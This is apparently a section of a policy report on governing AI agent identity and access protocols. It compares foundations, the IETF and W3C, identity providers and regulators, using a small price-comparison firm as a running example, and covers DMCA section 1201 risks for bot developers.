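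Section 1201 is the law most likely to expose agent developers to the legal threats that DRM researchers have faced. The Ninth Circuit has narrowed the hacking laws for agents like Comet's. Section 1201, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to it, and it bans distributing circumvention tools as well as using them. Suppose a booking site shows its photographs and menus only to agents on its trust list, and a volunteer publishes a program that makes any agent look like an ordinary browser. The site could call the program a circumvention tool, as the film studios did with DeCSS, and send GitHub a takedown notice, as Google did over Widevine.

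*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is already a precedent involving a bot. The bot, Glider, played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users. The game's maker, Blizzard, used software called Warden to detect and block bots, and Glider's developer modified the program to evade it. The Ninth Circuit held that Glider's users didn't infringe copyright by running a bot against the game's terms, but it still found the developer liable under section 1201 for selling a tool that got around Warden.

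The volunteer would have some good defences. *World of Warcraft* required an account and Blizzard's own software, whereas a restaurant's menu is usually open to anyone with a browser. A site that shows the same page to every human visitor can hardly argue that a signature check protects the page. Another federal appeals court has required a closer connection to copyright infringement than the Ninth Circuit does. These defences get weaker if sites put more pages behind logins or tokens, as PACT's critics fear they will.

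Srinivasan supports verified identity but warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel. The proposed remedies are simple registration, exemptions for small developers, and competition authorities monitoring how platforms use the technology. The patent terms for agent protocols would provide none of these. Even if Cloudflare or Google licensed every patent on Web Bot Auth for free, a website could still sue a volunteer whose bot compares dinner prices. The federal exemption for security research probably wouldn't help the volunteer, because comparing prices isn't security testing.

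## The candidates for governing agent protocols and the case for each

Suppose a two-person firm builds an agent that compares the prices of washing machines. The agent requests pages slowly, signs every request correctly and infringes no patents. But most large shops rely on a few filtering companies to decide which bots to admit, and these companies accept an agent only if an issuer on their lists vouches for it. Six weeks before the winter sales, one issuer has rejected the firm for being too small and the others haven't replied.

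The firm needs a body with the power to hear its complaint, a rule it can cite, and a decision before the sales. No candidate is neutral. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls the main parties' interests "structurally opposed". AI companies gain from open access, publishers from access they can control and charge for, infrastructure providers from controlling the point that traffic must pass through, and regulators from accountability that the others won't provide voluntarily. The paper leaves the choice of a governing body to other researchers. The firm shares the AI companies' interest in open access but has none of their bargaining power.

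### Leading companies and their foundation

According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation aims to stop agents from splitting into incompatible groups, each tied to one vendor. Large companies are well placed to prevent this because a protocol is only useful if others adopt it. As Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, smaller developers may struggle to get even a better design adopted. Google, by contrast, launched A2A with many large businesses as partners.

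The same paper warns that a company that earns its money from advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block other agents' advertisements, and that a dominant company might build an ID system that doesn't recognize its rivals' IDs. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, expect each kind of company to push for standards where it is already strong. Device makers and phone operators favour shared rules for data transport and identity, while cloud providers and app platforms favour rules for the messages that agents exchange. A foundation can broker a deal among these companies, but the washing-machine firm has nothing to offer in the negotiation.

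A single company can also vouch for agents. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an engineer at Block welcomes the company's programme for signed agents because it lets websites trust Goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Critics worry about who approves the agents. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, describes the programme as an index of agents that Cloudflare verifies and approves. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that signatures are the right tool but objects that the design makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". Nemethi was writing for Agent Community, which promotes its own discovery protocol. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* similarly criticises Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers and asks for community-driven alternatives.

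Two months after Nemethi's post, Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a registry format that partly answers these critics. A registry in this format is a list of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write one and host it anywhere, and a website can import several. A group of universities could list research crawlers, and a consumer group could list honest price-comparison agents. But a shop that doesn't want customers to compare prices has a good reason not to import the consumer group's list.

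### The IETF and the W3C

Chan, Wei and their co-authors suggest specialized institutions modelled on the IETF, without naming an existing body to take charge. They think governments, industry and civil society will all have to take part, but don't say who would fund these institutions or appoint the people who run them. For critics of the tokens that Cloudflare and the browser makers announced in June 2026, ai.rud.is recommends the IETF's Privacy Pass group, where outsiders can still influence the technical design. The W3C's strategy staff want the W3C to govern agent protocols.

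The main attraction of the IETF is that anyone can take part. The washing-machine firm could join a mailing list tomorrow and raise an objection without paying. Critics of Web Bot Auth won changes to the draft this way. But the working group's charter excludes judging the reputation of bots, and neither the IETF nor the W3C runs the lists that filtering companies use. Shops could therefore still block the firm's agents even if the protocol met all of its objections.

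Simpler standards would leave less to govern. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos et al., 2025) proposes that agents communicate through ordinary web requests. Each agent would publish a description of itself at a fixed address, in any format, because other agents' language models could read it. Search engines would index these descriptions so that agents could find one another. No company would have to approve an agent before it went online. This is attractive, but the paper leaves trust and security for others to solve, and the firm's problem is that nobody trusts it. The search engines could also become gatekeepers.

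### Identity bodies and the companies that hold accounts

The OpenID Foundation publishes the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending it to agents:

1. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms who its account holders are.
2. The user registers the agent with that provider. A company that makes agents could do this automatically when the user creates one.
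3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to both the user's identity and the agent's and sets limits on what the agent may do.
4. A website that trusts the provider checks all of this before letting the agent in.

South and his co-authors suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers. The foundation would maintain the protocol, but the companies that hold people's accounts would do the vouching. This could start quickly, because websites already use such logins and engineers know how to secure them. It also gives the website a person to hold responsible.

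The best objection, from the same paper, is that a few large providers would handle every login and could see which services each person's agents use, creating "a potential single point of surveillance". The paper's alternative is the W3C's verifiable credentials, which don't depend on a central provider and can be limited to the facts a website needs. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID already has, such as cancelling a permission.

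*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, gives the job to deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users. It would give an ID to each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID could link to safety certificates or a record of past incidents. The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where a system moves money or contacts real people, so an agent that only reads prices would have little need for an ID.

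None of these designs helps the washing-machine firm much. Its agent doesn't act for a shopper with an account at the shop, so a provider could vouch only for the firm itself, and the shop could then identify the firm and block its agent. South warned in the OpenID Foundation's paper that reliable identification could produce a "two-tiered web", where trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

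### Governments

Many countries already regulate the companies that issue digital identities to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending these laws to agents. The laws provide for accreditation of issuers, a responsible regulator or ministry, and some form of liability or redress. They also let a business rely on a credential from an accredited issuer without checking the underlying facts again. The plan's technical protocols currently belong to their developer, a company called Nooriam. An independent standards body could take them over later, as the IETF took over Netscape's SSL, the encryption protocol for secure websites, and turned it into TLS.

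A government can bind companies that never joined a standards group, and courts can usually review what its regulators decide. A government could also fill an existing gap. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that no technical standard covered delegation from beginning to end.

But accreditation wouldn't necessarily get the firm into the shops. The identity laws that the proposal describes allow a business to rely on an accredited credential but don't require it to admit whoever holds one. A 2024 EU law goes further for people and will require the largest online platforms to accept national identity wallets from users who choose to log in with them. A similar duty for agents would help the firm a great deal, but it would also take away some of the shops' control over their own websites and give a government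 the power to refuse accreditation to a watchdog's agent that it dislikes.

### Dividing the work, and where the firm could complain

The American system for signing phone calls already divides the work among standards bodies, an industry board and a regulator that hears appeals. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a similar separation for agents, with one decision on who may register them and another on which directories may list which kinds. A directory approved to list manufacturing agents couldn't automatically list medical ones. Each decision would leave a record that software can verify, so a rejected firm could prove who had turned it down, but the record wouldn't show whether the refusal was fair.

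Divided responsibility also makes it easier to pass on a complaint. The shop can blame its filtering company's settings, the filtering company can say that no issuer vouched for the agent, and the issuer can say that shops expect it to be strict. At the end of 2026 the firm would have roughly these options:

| Who could hear the complaint | Under what rule | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer or filtering company | Its own policy, which it can change | Whenever it chooses |
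| Agentic AI Foundation or OpenID Foundation | Rules on their own projects, members and specifications, not on whom a website admits | No known procedure for this complaint |
| IETF | An appeals procedure that covers only IETF decisions | The firm has two months to appeal, and the IETF must answer within a "reasonable" time |
| W3C | A procedure for objections to W3C decisions | Probably months (the 2017 appeal over EME took about ten weeks) |
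| A US court | Antitrust law, which seldom forces a company to deal with anyone | Often years |
| A digital identity regulator | Accreditation rules, if lawmakers extend them to agents | Not until the law changes |

Only the issuer or the filtering company could solve the problem within six weeks, and one of them caused it. Europe's Digital Markets Act requires some dominant platforms to make their services work with those of rivals, but Chan, Wei and their co-authors think it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

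The Agentic AI Foundation could make a fair appeals process a condition of membership, though it hasn't done so. The condition would apply to Cloudflare, which is a Platinum member. The IETF has no members, so it can't set a condition like this. However, Cloudflare and the other Platinum members would have to vote for the foundation's condition, and a filtering company that disliked it could leave.

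### More issuers and a right of appeal

The conditions that ai.rud.is set for human-visitor tokens in June 2026 would also help the firm. The blog calls for many independent issuers, accreditation with appeals, no penalty for visitors without tokens, and exceptions for useful bots. It also calls for a guarantee that nobody can link a token to a person, even if issuers later tighten their checks to stop people from selling tokens. According to the blog, each condition conflicts with the commercial interests of the companies behind the tokens.

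Having several issuers would prevent a repeat of what happened to Maddock, who had no alternative when Google refused him Widevine. But the filtering companies and shops must also agree to accept the new issuers. They could evade this condition by saying they accept ten issuers while accepting only the two largest.

If some issuers vouch for any agent that pays, careful shops will trust only the famous ones, and they might have good reason to. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one, presumably because the worst websites had the most to gain from being certified.

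Accreditation would set a minimum standard for issuers, and appeals would let rejected applicants challenge their decisions. American phone companies can already appeal, but Maddock couldn't. Issuers would have to accept an outside judge, which they probably won't do unless a law or a large group of websites requires it. Even then, they could evade the rule with vague criteria or slow appeals. A deadline would help. If an issuer didn't answer within two weeks, for example, the applicant could get a temporary token for a small number of requests per day.

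### Unsigned visitors and exceptions for research

Optional signatures can become compulsory, as they did for bulk email. To prevent this on the web, ai.rud.is calls for a covenant under which websites may let visitors with tokens through faster but never penalize those without them. Every large website and filtering company would have to agree to it.

The distinction is hard to enforce. Suppose a shop shows a CAPTCHA to 10% of unsigned visitors today and to 60% next year, while signed visitors never see one. The shop can call this a fast lane for signed visitors, though everyone else waits longer than before. Enforcing the promise would require a fixed baseline and somebody to measure against it.

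In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues take the softer position that services handling financial transactions could limit the number of requests from systems without IDs, but should still let them in. This seems more realistic, because a website under heavy load has to slow some requests. It would suit the washing-machine firm as long as the limit let the firm check every price each day, but a limit of ten pages per day would effectively be a refusal.

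The makers of the main agents could also leave a random 5% or 10% of their requests unsigned, a holdback like the one Google's engineers considered for Web Environment Integrity. A website that refused every unsigned bot would then lose some visits it wanted. The makers would have to accept those failed visits, and they could drop the holdback at any time.

Exceptions for research and archiving would address a different failure. Browser DRM left archives unsure whether they could preserve films, and fear of lawsuits discouraged research on Widevine. ai.rud.is would also exempt internet measurement and accessibility tools. Websites could agree to these exceptions through a shared list, such as the registry of academic agents that Cloudflare mentions as a possibility. But commercial scrapers would try to pass as researchers, and checks to stop them would again raise the question of who vouches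 for whom. Websites could also define research narrowly, which might exclude the washing-machine firm because it is a business. A consumer group's price checkers might qualify, but a public list would reveal them to the shops they were testing, so they would need an anonymous credential like the one Rescorla and Barnes propose.

### A covenant, open code and seats for users

EFF failed to get a covenant not to sue for EME because adding one to an existing project required consensus. A covenant for agent protocols would have a better chance if a new group made it a condition of joining. It could protect people who test signature checks for flaws and developers who build compatible agents. The W3C or the OpenID Foundation would suit it better than the IETF, because engineers at the IETF usually can't bind their employers.

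Even a well-written covenant would not bind many of the likely plaintiffs. The companies that write agent protocols mostly make agents or filter traffic, while those that want to keep out price-comparison agents are often shops, which can simply decline to sign. Amazon is an important exception because it both makes agents and runs a shop. A signatory could still send a takedown notice or sue for breach of contract unless the covenant covered those too.

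An open reference implementation is working code that anyone can copy and compare with their own. It would prevent companies from hiding essential steps in closed software. The protocol's maintainers can provide one without asking anyone else, and developers have already released open versions of Web Bot Auth. EME also had an open system, Clear Key, but film services didn't have to accept it. Agent protocols could fail in the same way if websites accepted only certified copies of the code, so open code helps the firm only if websites also promise to treat it like any other implementation.

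Funded seats for users are meant to correct an imbalance in who attends. Few people from civil society helped write EME, and consumer groups that join the Agentic AI Foundation for free have no vote. A foundation's board could pay for the seats out of its dues, or a government or charity could fund them. The European Union has long helped fund ANEC, a consumer group that takes part in European standards work but can't vote on the standards. Users' representatives can improve a document, but companies can outvote or ignore them. Companies could also choose an agreeable representative, so consumer groups should make the appointment, and the funding should last for several years. Even then, one or two people would have to follow work at the IETF, the W3C and several other bodies.

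### The case for refusing to standardize

Some people doubt that standards bodies should help with enforcement at all. EFF's objections to EME and Web Bot Auth suggest a similar doubt, and the IETF's refusal to design for wiretaps is the clearest precedent. Without a common standard, a shop that wants to block price-comparison agents has to guess which visitors they are, and some will get through. A standard can give any shop a reliable way to block them, and lets the shop say that it is only following accepted practice.

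Standards are also hard to undo. Chan and colleagues give the example of BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. Any network can claim a route to any other, and the protocol doesn't check the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Engineers have designed a more secure version, but networks have been slow to adopt it because each gains little until the others switch. If agent protocols give too much power to a few issuers, the firm could face the same problem for decades.

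Defenders of standardization reply that if standards bodies refuse to act, companies will use private systems instead. Companies were using both EME and Web Bot Auth before a standards body adopted them. Companies that run private systems don't have to publish minutes or answer objections. Sharma and colleagues add that letting the market choose a system doesn't make that system open, since the most popular messaging apps still mostly don't work with one another.

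This reply is convincing when a few willing companies can run the system by themselves. A shop, a filtering company and an agent's maker can check signatures on their own, so an IETF refusal would have changed little. The reply is weaker when the system needs others who might refuse to cooperate. Tokens for human visitors work only if browsers store and present them, so a refusal by Apple or Mozilla could matter more than one by the IETF.

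A standards body can also refuse only part of a system, for example by publishing a method for signing requests but declining to standardize hardware attestation or a permanent code for each user. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reports a test suggested by Cloudflare that would help to decide what to refuse. Under this test, a method is acceptable only if anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, Cloudflare wrote, "we should stop". The IETF or the W3C could adopt this test and refuse to publish anything that fails it. That would protect people like Maddock who build browsers, but perhaps not the washing-machine firm, because a shop could admit every browser and still turn away every bot.
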